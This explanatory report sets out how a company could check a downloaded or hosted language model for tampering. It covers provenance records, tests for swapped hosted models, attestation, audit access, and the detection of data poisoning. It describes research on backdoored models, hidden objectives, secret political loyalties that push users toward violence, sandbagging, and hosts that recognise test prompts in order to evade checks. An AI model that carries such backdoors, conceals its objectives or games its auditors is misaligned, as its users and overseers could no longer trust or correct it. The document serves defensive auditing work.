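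Hugging Face (2026) reports that individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and redistribute models now determine a meaningful part of what typical users can run. For example, Hugging Face hosts more than 9,000 "abliterated" models, which are copies altered so that they no longer refuse requests. The maker of an abliterated model announces that change, but users usually have no record to confirm that it was the only one.

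An AI bill of materials is meant to supply such a record. It lists a model's components and origins, including its base model, datasets and licence, in a form that programs can read. The idea comes from ordinary software, where a company can search these lists to find which of its products contain a faulty component.

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested how much of this information is available by using an automatic tool to generate bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models from what publishers had put in their repositories. The average bill scored 54.31 out of 100 for completeness, which is generous because 20 points are for basic fields the tool always filled in. The part covering datasets, limitations and similar matters was on average only 19.5 percent complete. About 39 percent of the bills named a dataset, and only 211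 contained a meaningful description of the model.

Even a complete bill of materials would contain only what the publisher wrote. A record made automatically during training is better evidence. Erfan and colleagues mention AIBoMGen, a tool that records the datasets, settings and file hashes while training runs, then signs the result. The user still has to trust whoever operated the tool, but a false entry would require deliberate interference, not just an omission.

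Buyers can also test the weights to check a model's claimed ancestry. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. If Larkfield's model turned out to be unrelated to the one its page names, the company would have a good reason to stop. If the two are related, the engineer still has to compare the weights more closely to find out what the fine-tuning changed. Watermarks, hidden patterns that a developer builds into a model's output to identify it, are less dependable because compression, fine-tuning or merging with another model can make them undetectable.

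### Testing a hosted service

If Larkfield paid a hosting company to run the model, it would have no files to hash, and the host could save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model.

Some sellers appear to do this. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited three unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Of 24 services offered under the name of a particular model, 11 failed an identity test, and another 3 gave answers noticeably different from the official ones. On a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82 percent through Google and about 37 percent through the resellers. Most such resellers are anonymous individuals, so the results are weak evidence about established hosting companies.

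If the advertised model is open-weight, a customer can compare the service with their own copy. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that does this with about 200 ordinary prompts. The customer runs each answer through the local copy to see how surprising the model finds it. The surprise of token t is s_t = −log p_t, where p_t is the probability that the model gave to that token. The model's probabilities also determine how much surprise to expect on average, H_t, and its variance, σ_t². The score for the whole answer is

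z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²).

Answers that the advertised model could easily have written score near 0, while a score above 3 is unusual.

Honest hosts also differ in settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Such settings tend to shift all the scores together. The test therefore finds the temperature at which the scores come closest to cancelling out, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if that count is higher than honest settings would normally produce.

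The test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent on 26 honest services. The researchers also simulated hosts that sent 10 percent of requests to another model, using 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. In 13 of these, the test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time, and the median was 99 percent. But in one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model at the same size, the test never detected it. Even when that substitute answered 25 percent of requests, the test detected it only 7 percent of the time. A test cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics chip.

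Frequent testing also makes false alarms likely. If each test has a 6.9 percent chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, a customer who tests an honest service every week has a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.931^52) of at least one false alarm in a year. A single alarm is therefore a reason to run a larger test before accusing anyone.

A real difference still has to be interpreted. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which proposes a similar comparison, notes that it could come from compression, fine-tuning, an added prompt or a different model. Ordinary variation between hosts is large enough to defeat methods that treat a model's output as a direct sign of its identity, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026). A dishonest host might also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model,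 a countermeasure discussed in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). Zhang and colleagues caution that a service that passes a test may later use a different model.

These tests are poorly suited to finding backdoors, because 200 ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the trigger. With a closed model, the customer can only compare a reseller's answers with those of the official service, which doesn't show whether the official model is sound.

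### What hardware attestation adds

In hardware attestation, the host's processor gives the customer a signed statement of what it is running. This relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to alter. When the service starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software and weights loaded there. The customer sends a random number, which prevents the host from reusing an old statement, and the processor signs it together with the hashes, using a key the manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

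*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* contrasts this cryptographic evidence with the probabilistic evidence from studying a model's answers. The difference matters for tampering because altering even one weight changes the hash, so a host could not pass off a backdoored copy as the original, even if the two gave identical answers to every test prompt.

Attestation works only if the host offers it and the customer knows which hashes to expect. Anyone can compute these for a published open-weight model, but for a closed model the developer or an auditor would have to supply them. Attestation also covers only what the hardware measured. If the host later loads an adapter from elsewhere, the hashes of the original weights will still match. Customers must also trust the hardware manufacturer, since anyone who obtained its signing keys could forge attestation statements. If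 the published model already contained a backdoor, attestation would confirm only that the host is running that backdoored model.

### When the running model differs from the one checked

Larkfield has the same problem on its own servers. Its engineer may test the full 140 GB model, and the company may then run a version compressed to 4 bits per weight to save money. The compressed file has a different hash, so the original signature doesn't cover it.

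This is common with models that people run on their own machines. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face. None had recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file. For 148, the source weights and any calibration data were available, and only the record of the software version and the settings used to build it was missing.

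These details matter because processors can round differently. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it does both operations in one step and rounds at the end, it gets 0.0088. During compression, such small differences lead to different stored weights. The differences are harmless, but because of them a mismatched hash no longer proves tampering.

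Liu and Tsai remedied this by switching off the setting that combines the two operations. They got identical files on two types of processor, and perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 0.06 percent. In a trial with four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight published files exactly on one type of processor once they had supplied the missing details. If publishers recorded these details, other people could check their work. A signature on the compressed file alone would show who made it, but not whether it is a faithful copy of the original.

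Larkfield can avoid the question by doing its own compression from the files it has verified. It would still have to test the compressed model, because compression changes nearly every weight slightly. Researchers have shown that a model can behave well at full precision and badly after compression.

Other changes can leave the main file untouched. An adapter, a new chat template or a new system prompt (the standing instructions that software places before the user's message) alters a model's behaviour without changing the hash of the base weights. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current checks cover the model file but not the whole environment in which it runs, and that later fine-tuning requires a new signature. Running the model on a different chip can also change some answers, because a rounding difference may change which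 of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice.

Larkfield should therefore check the configuration that its programmers will use. The owner can record the hashes of the weights, any adapter, the chat template and the system prompt, along with the software versions and chip type. The engineer then runs the test prompts on that exact setup, and again whenever one of these items changes.

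## Getting enough access to the model

Larkfield's engineer now has a fixed setup to test. The engineer's access to the model and its history limits what the tests can reveal. Larkfield has the weights but not the fine-tuning data, while an auditor invited by a developer may see both and talk to the developer's staff.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts tests by the access they need. "Grey-box" access falls between black-box and white-box access and gives a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model. The table divides these categories further and adds a reference model, a copy known to be clean.

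| Access | Tests it makes possible | Does Larkfield have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Fixed sets of test prompts, hand-written attempts to provoke bad behaviour, automated conversations | Yes |
| Output probabilities | Searches for unusual inputs, guided by how close the model came to giving a certain answer | Yes |
| Weights | Faster searches using gradients, study of internal activity, further training to bring out dormant abilities | Yes |
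| A reference model | Comparing the suspect model's weights and answers with those of a clean copy | Yes, if it trusts the original model's developer |
| Training data | Looking for poisoned examples, tracing a behaviour to its source | No |
| Staff and documents | Reviewing code and training methods, aiming new tests at what the developer's own tests left out | Only a one-page description |

A gradient measures how a small change in the input would change the model's answer. It lets a search program move towards a suspicious input instead of guessing.

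Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any program on the weights through an interface but can't copy them. This permits every test in the "weights" row, so a developer who refuses to hand over the weights could still allow a full examination.

Some proposals would give evaluators more access when the risk is higher. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that queries and minimal information may be enough to evaluate a minor update to an existing model, while a big jump in capability calls for grey-box access and substantial information. This approach makes sense for dangerous capabilities but is a poor guide to checking for tampering, because someone can plant a backdoor in a minor update as easily as in a major one.

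### The argument about query-only audits

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access. The auditor sees only outputs, which protects the developer's trade secrets. The same test works on models of any design, and repeating a query is easy. The auditor also examines the system that people actually use, including any filters around the model. However, the results may not match the system's behaviour in practice if the model is backdoored or the host is dishonest, although the paper says a match is guaranteed.

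Casper and colleagues reply that no finite number of queries can rule out a failure without further assumptions, and that query tests have proved unreliable for finding backdoors. Queries also don't show which part of a system produced an answer. If an output filter blocks a harmful reply, the tester learns little about the model behind it, which someone may later use without the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

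Access to the model's internal activity can provide evidence that a behaviour is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier could predict from the internal activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to treat the two differently. That would be better evidence than many sample conversations, although the classifier might be too weak to find the difference. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet analyse a large model thoroughly in this way. They also ask auditors to state what access they had, since readers need to know this to interpret a finding of no problems.

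Their argument establishes that more access allows more tests. Whether auditors with more access actually find more planted behaviour is a question for experiments.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the best-known experiment in March 2025 as *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave a language model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. They first taught it about errors that such programs supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of those errors and to conceal that it was doing so.

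Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find it. The successful teams studied the model's internal activity, tried unusual prompts and searched the training data.

This result is only weak evidence that deeper access helps. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team limited to queries. The three successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Method may also have mattered. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) credits Marks and colleagues with a technique that doesn't require the weights, in which the tester makes the model write the user's next message. This may bring out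 things the model hides when it answers as the assistant.

A later experiment tested whether auditors could identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Black-box access was not enough, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. But the experiment had only one team of auditors and ten models, which *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) states is too few to estimate detection rates. A team can't repeat the exercise, because after the first attempt it knows the answer. Several techniques seemed promising only when the researchers tried them afterwards, knowing which models were sandbagging.

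### How much an auditor needs to know in advance

An auditor's prior knowledge can matter as much as access. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters that had a secret loyalty to one politician. When a user held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The behaviour appeared in about 70 percent of test conversations that met the conditions.

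Lamerton and Roger then audited the models as if they knew less. They used five kinds of fixed prompt:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the opening words of its answer, so that it has to continue from them
- writing the opening of a hidden scratchpad in which it plans its answer
- giving it plain text to continue, without the usual chat format
- letting it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own

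For each kind, they collected 30 answers from every model at every level of prior knowledge. They also ran 20 conversations per model and level with Petri, an automated auditor in which one AI model talks to the suspect model and another scores the conversations. The table shows how often the audits exposed the loyalty. The results for fixed prompts cover the three models and a variant of the middle one.

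| What the auditor knew | Fixed prompts | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Little different from clean models |
| The objective may be a secret loyalty | 0% | Little different from clean models |
| Also the situation that activates it, but not who benefits | 0% | Little different from clean models |
| Who benefits, but not the situation | 0–17%, depending on method and model | Little different from clean models |
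| Both | 18% (7-billion model) | 40–50% |

When the auditor knew only who benefited, direct questions worked best, exposing the loyalty in 7 to 17 percent of answers. Writing the start of the model's scratchpad never exposed it.

In the bottom row, the auditor has been told both facts and is confirming a suspicion more than searching for something hidden. Clean models also gave loyal-looking answers in Petri's conversations, and the smallest did so 70 percent of the time. An auditor without a clean copy to compare against could easily have accused the wrong model. Lamerton and Roger also repeated the fixed-prompt audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians' names. The rates were 4 to 8 percent, compared with 18 percent for the real target, so such comparisons can help to confirm a suspected loyalty.

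The zero detection rates are uncertain, because no detections in 30 answers is compatible with a true rate of about 10 percent. The 600 such answers at each level are firmer evidence, but they came from only ten prompts per method, each used three times, and better prompts might have detected more. On the other hand, Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-resourced attacker could produce a loyalty that activates more reliably than theirs, so real cases could be more harmful than these models.

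An auditor can try every combination of beneficiary and situation, but the number of conversations grows quickly. Testing 200 politicians in 25 situations, with 20 Petri conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations. Larkfield's threat list makes the audit much smaller. If the company worries about favouritism towards one of five cloud providers in any of ten programming situations, the audit needs 1,000 conversations, though it would still miss a beneficiary that isn't on the list.

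### Automated auditors with different tools

Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box methods, so their results don't show how much access to the weights would have helped. Sheshadri and colleagues used AuditBench to compare methods with and without that access. AuditBench is a collection of 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. These models are the closest in size to Larkfield's. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and rarely admits to it.

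The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated each altered model 16 times with each set of tools. In each investigation, it wrote up to 25,000 tokens and ended with ten guesses. The researchers counted a success if any guess described the planted behaviour.

| Tools the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
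| Plain text to continue, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write user messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Petri's reports on 50 conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The tools in the last row require the weights, as do several others that read the model's internal activity. On the models that were easiest to audit, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the models most thoroughly trained not to confess, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. For the hardest group, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points.

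Access to the weights shouldn't make an auditor worse, since the auditor can still run every black-box test, but the agent had limited time and used some of it badly. Models altered to be more honest often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. After reading Petri's reports, it questioned the suspect model about a third as often as without them. In one case, a tool for reading internal activity pointed to programming contests. The planted behaviour was cheating on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Petri was also at a disadvantage because its standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve.

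The three best tools count as black-box because they don't read the weights, but they need more than ordinary chat access. The tester must be able to write part of the model's answer or remove the chat format, which the provider of a closed model may not allow. Larkfield can do both on its own machine.

But Larkfield shouldn't expect to catch 58 percent of planted behaviours. The agent knew that every model had one, could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, and never had to decide whether a model was clean. Many of the behaviours also appear in ordinary conversation, unlike a backdoor with a rare trigger. A more capable agent might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect how researchers package the tools to matter less as agents improve. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* concluded at the end of 2025 that people were still better at detection than automated auditors.

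### Terms of service, secrecy and fear of leaks

Auditors looking for planted behaviour often have to send prompts that resemble misuse. To test for the loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models, for example, they have to mention political violence. Larkfield can send such prompts to its own copy, but someone who sends them to a closed model may break the provider's rules.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that in March 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and other companies prohibited much of this work. Companies could close a researcher's account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether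 its image generator copied existing works. Suspended researchers could lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and bans on their credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

A company could also sue. Longpre and colleagues point to the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and to a section of US copyright law on getting round technical protections. They found that some researchers chose less sensitive topics or shared their findings only with friends. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who had decided to do such research, so it leaves out anyone the rules deterred completely. Companies may also have changed their terms since 2024. Open-weight models appeal to researchers partly because someone who has downloaded one has no account to lose.

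Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving access. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the weights of a leading model represent a huge investment and may be dangerous in the wrong hands. Deep access goes mostly to people with close ties to the developer, such as employees. Casper and colleagues think auditors need not be a greater risk than staff, given suitable contracts and penalties. Staff already carry knowledge between companies, since developers regularly hire researchers from their competitors.

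Auditors also have reasons to keep their test questions secret from the developer. If the developer sees the questions, they may end up in its training data, and the next model will do well on them because it was trained on them. In an audit for tampering, a dishonest developer would also learn from the questions what the auditor suspects.

### Safe harbours for researchers

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues propose two kinds. Under a legal safe harbour, the company would not sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and reports flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would not suspend these testers' accounts, or would at least give them a transparent way to appeal. Longpre and colleagues want someone other than the company to judge good faith. Universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers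 in advance and take responsibility for any misuse.

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, according to the Federation of American Scientists. OpenAI extended its existing protections to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues found the new scope ambiguous.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organisations with security researchers, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to take legal action over it, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. They also promise to support researchers if a third party pursues them over authorised work, and can show a banner on their HackerOne profile to advertise that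 they take part, according to CyberScoop.

Such promises bind only the companies that make them, and they can't protect a researcher from criminal charges. A researcher with a safe harbour can also ask a closed model more questions than before, but still can't examine its weights or data.

### Auditors on the developer's premises

Developers can keep the weights on their own machines and have the auditor work on site. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts who visit sites.

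AI companies gave outside evaluators more access during 2026. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

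OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with four outside organisations taking part. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Another, Transluce, has a six-week on-site project to review OpenAI's own alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

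NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and quotes the terms. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators may see versions of the model saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and documents, and may talk to staff. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

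That last right makes a secrecy clause much less harmful, because readers can at least learn where the gaps are. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, says evaluators should be open about their access, keep full editorial control, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

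This access covers nearly every row of the table at the start of this section. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model is too late for some dangers, such as a misaligned model that tries to poison its successor during development. But the OpenAI pilot is mainly about whether models misbehave on their own and whether the company would notice. Evaluators looking for a loyalty that an executive had planted would need different terms, because the company still decides which records they see.

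### Tests inside sealed hardware

An auditor can also use a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, to test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, one side rents a cloud machine with an enclave whose memory the cloud provider can't read, and both sides check the enclave's signed attestation statement. The developer then sends in the weights and the code that runs the model, and the auditor sends in the test questions and the code that scores the answers.

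Each side reviews the other's code before anything runs. Each may black out parts of its own code that contain trade secrets. Software in the enclave checks that these parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Once both sides have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to the recipients they agreed on.

The first trial, in 2024, involved the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the software. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions, so neither side had a real secret to protect. The evaluation took less than two hours once the model and data were in place, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

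In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a trial in which both the model and the test questions were actually secret. The model was Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the questions came from an unused, private part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Staff at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) encrypted the questions and evaluated the answers. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts.

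The protection had gaps. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code for running the model, because the code used proprietary components that would have been too much work to replace. Google's services also signed and verified the hardware's statement, and outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm that it matched its published source. These gaps matter little for preventing accidental leaks of test questions. But an auditor who suspected Google itself of tampering would be relying on Google for the model, the cloud machine and the proof that the enclave was sound.

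Larger models are another problem. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still said such methods needed to become significantly more efficient before they would suit the most advanced models. Trask and colleagues say the extra computing is below 5 percent, and that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. But their trial used a single graphics chip, and the largest models would need a cluster of protected machines.

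Code review is especially burdensome in a search for hidden behaviour. Both sides can approve a benchmark in advance because it is one fixed program, but an investigator like the one in AuditBench decides what to try next after seeing each answer. If the developer had to approve every new program, the search would be slow, and the developer could follow the auditor's reasoning. The two sides would probably have to agree beforehand on a broad set of permitted tools. An enclave could then also run tests that read the weights, and release only the findings.

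*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a protocol for sealed tests in which the hardware signs the result together with the hashes of the model and the test. Users of a hosted service could later get proof that they are using the model that produced the result. However, the protocol allows the audit to run on a compressed version of the model while the developer deploys the full one, which is a weakness when checking for tampering.

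Larkfield has already downloaded the weights, so it doesn't need an enclave to test them. It lacks the fine-tuning data, but it can ask the group for it. If the group won't publish the data, it might let the engineer read it under a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement would have to allow the engineer to tell Larkfield about anything suspicious.

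## Checking the training data

Suppose the group agrees to show Larkfield its fine-tuning data, a set of 50,000 programming requests with answers. A backdoor that never appeared in a test conversation may still be visible in the data, as a few hundred unusual examples that taught the model its hidden rule.

### What a checker does with the data

The engineer would start by checking where the examples came from. Each should have a recorded source, such as a web address and date, a contractor, or the model that wrote it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers keep these records, along with a log of every filter and edit they apply. Any batch without a recorded source is a good one to read first.

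Next, the checker can look for patterns, using a program to find near-identical examples, count phrases that occur unusually often, and run a code scanner over all 50,000 answers. In the recipe assistant's data, comparing the requests whose answers mention pelicans with all the others would soon reveal the word "marmalade". In another technique, spectral signature analysis, the checker runs every example through the trained model, records the model's internal activity as a list of numbers, and flags the examples whose numbers are statistical outliers. *BhashaGuard* (2026) classes this as training data sanitization, which means removing poisoned examples before retraining the model.

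If testing has already revealed a suspicious answer, the engineer can work backwards from it. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. One common method uses gradients with respect to the weights, which describe how a small change to each weight would alter the model's error on a piece of text. Let g_q be the gradient for the suspicious answer and g_z the gradient for a training example z. The score is

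s(z) = (g_q · g_z) / (|g_q| |g_z|).

A score near 1 means training on z pushed the weights in the direction that makes the suspicious answer more likely. A score near 0 means training on z had little effect on how likely that answer is.

A high influence score doesn't mean an example is malicious, since good examples also influence the model. To defend models that summarise documents, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) therefore also checks the most influential examples for signs of poisoning. These include a gloomy summary of a cheerful document, or a summary with claims the document doesn't support.

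Finally, the engineer removes the suspect examples and trains the model again with the same settings. If the behaviour disappears, the removed examples probably caused it. Training another copy without an equal number of randomly chosen examples is a useful check, because a fragile behaviour might disappear after any change. If the behaviour remains without the suspect examples, either the engineer removed the wrong ones or the base model already had it. Larkfield could afford to repeat a fine-tuning run, but hardly anyone can afford to pretrain a large model again.

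### How few documents can plant a backdoor

Researchers used to assume that a poisoner had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The planted behaviour was harmless. The models were supposed to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and write normally otherwise.

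With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor didn't work reliably. With 250, it worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured success by the rise in perplexity after the trigger. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged, and the poisoned models finished training with rises above 200. In smaller fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the amount of clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

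The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as Larkfield's, so Banerjee and Aarne go further than the evidence when they take the study to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier work found harder to plant than gibberish. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic fine-tuning of the kind that turns a model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

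Even with these limits, the numbers are bad news for anyone who hopes to find poison by reading samples. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison made up 0.00016 percent of its text. If clean documents are about as long as poisoned ones, one document in 619,000 is poisoned. The chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n documents is

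1 − (1 − 1/619,000)^n.

If about 1.6 in every million training documents are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has a 1.6 percent chance of containing at least one. Raising that chance to 95 percent requires a sample of about 1.85 million documents, which would take one person about 15 working years to read at a minute each. The reader would also have to recognise the poison, and slightly insecure code is harder to spot than gibberish.

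Larkfield's fine-tuning data is much easier to check. If 250 of the 50,000 examples were poisoned, a random sample of 600 would have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one, and a programmer could read that many in a few days. Size, a serious obstacle with pretraining data, is therefore much less of one here. The difficulty is recognising a poisoned example.

### What filters and attribution methods caught

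Filters are meant to recognise poisoned examples automatically. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested four of them on a poisoned fine-tuning set. Three looked for unusual text, and the fourth was a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most configurations caught none of the poisoned examples. The best reached an F1 score of 0.378 and still missed most of them. F1 combines precision P (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and recall R (the share of poisoned examples that are flagged) as 2PR/(P + R), so a perfect filter scores 1. The filters had little to detect because the poisoned examples resembled ordinary, relevant training examples.

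Developers of pretraining datasets already filter heavily, mainly to remove junk. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how well this protects against poison by placing test comments in archived web pages and running standard filters over the pages. Only 5.5 percent of the pages with captured test comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2 percent of the pages with their natural comments. The filters were removing poor web pages, largely regardless of whether anyone had poisoned them. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their web text. In the same study, rewriting removed the less natural kinds of poison but was less effective against plausible false claims.

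Even a far more accurate filter would involve a difficult trade-off. If it caught 99.9 percent of poisoned documents, a poisoner would have to get 250,000 into the collected data for 250 to remain. Banerjee and Aarne do a similar calculation and conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters let through enough to compromise a model, because the larger number is still a tiny share of a leading model's training data. They may underrate the benefit, since 250,000 related documents are much harder to place unnoticed than 250. False positives are a bigger problem. The 13-billion-parameter model's training text would be about 155 million documents of the length assumed above. A filter that wrongly flagged 1 percent of clean documents would discard about 1.5 million of them to catch 250 poisoned ones.

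These losses may also be uneven. *TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for data that mixes text and images, warns that removing more examples from some sources than from others can change the make-up of the remaining data. It adds that removing an example doesn't prove its contributor had bad intent, which Larkfield should keep in mind before accusing the group.

Attribution methods do somewhat better, though they need a suspicious behaviour to start from. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested several on a model with 8 billion parameters, using a set of science questions that included backdoored examples. Each method ranked the training examples by their estimated contribution to the planted behaviour. The table gives the share of top-ranked examples that were poisoned, averaged over three training runs.

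| Ranking method | Top 5% of examples | Top 10% of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Size of the gradient | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Similar gradients, measured on the whole response | 14.7% | 14.1% |
| Similar gradients, measured on the answer's margin over the alternatives | 33.5% | 29.4% |
| Similar internal activity | 35.1% | 24.1% |

The two gradient-similarity rows use the same basic method but define the behaviour to be explained differently. Asking why the model preferred this answer to the others worked more than twice as well as asking why it wrote the whole response. The method based on similar internal activity did best on average in the top 5 percent, but its results varied too much between training runs for a checker to rely on them.

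The random result suggests that about a tenth of all the examples were poisoned. If so, even with a rate of 33.5 percent, the top 5 percent contained only about a sixth of the poisoned examples. Removing them would leave most of the poison in place. In a real attack, poisoned examples are also likely to be much rarer than one in ten.

There is also some doubt about what the scores mean. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that estimated influence can correspond only weakly to the effect of actually removing the examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. Larkfield should use high scores to decide which examples to read early, and should retrain before drawing conclusions.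 If the group does the analysis itself, the two sides should agree on the method beforehand.

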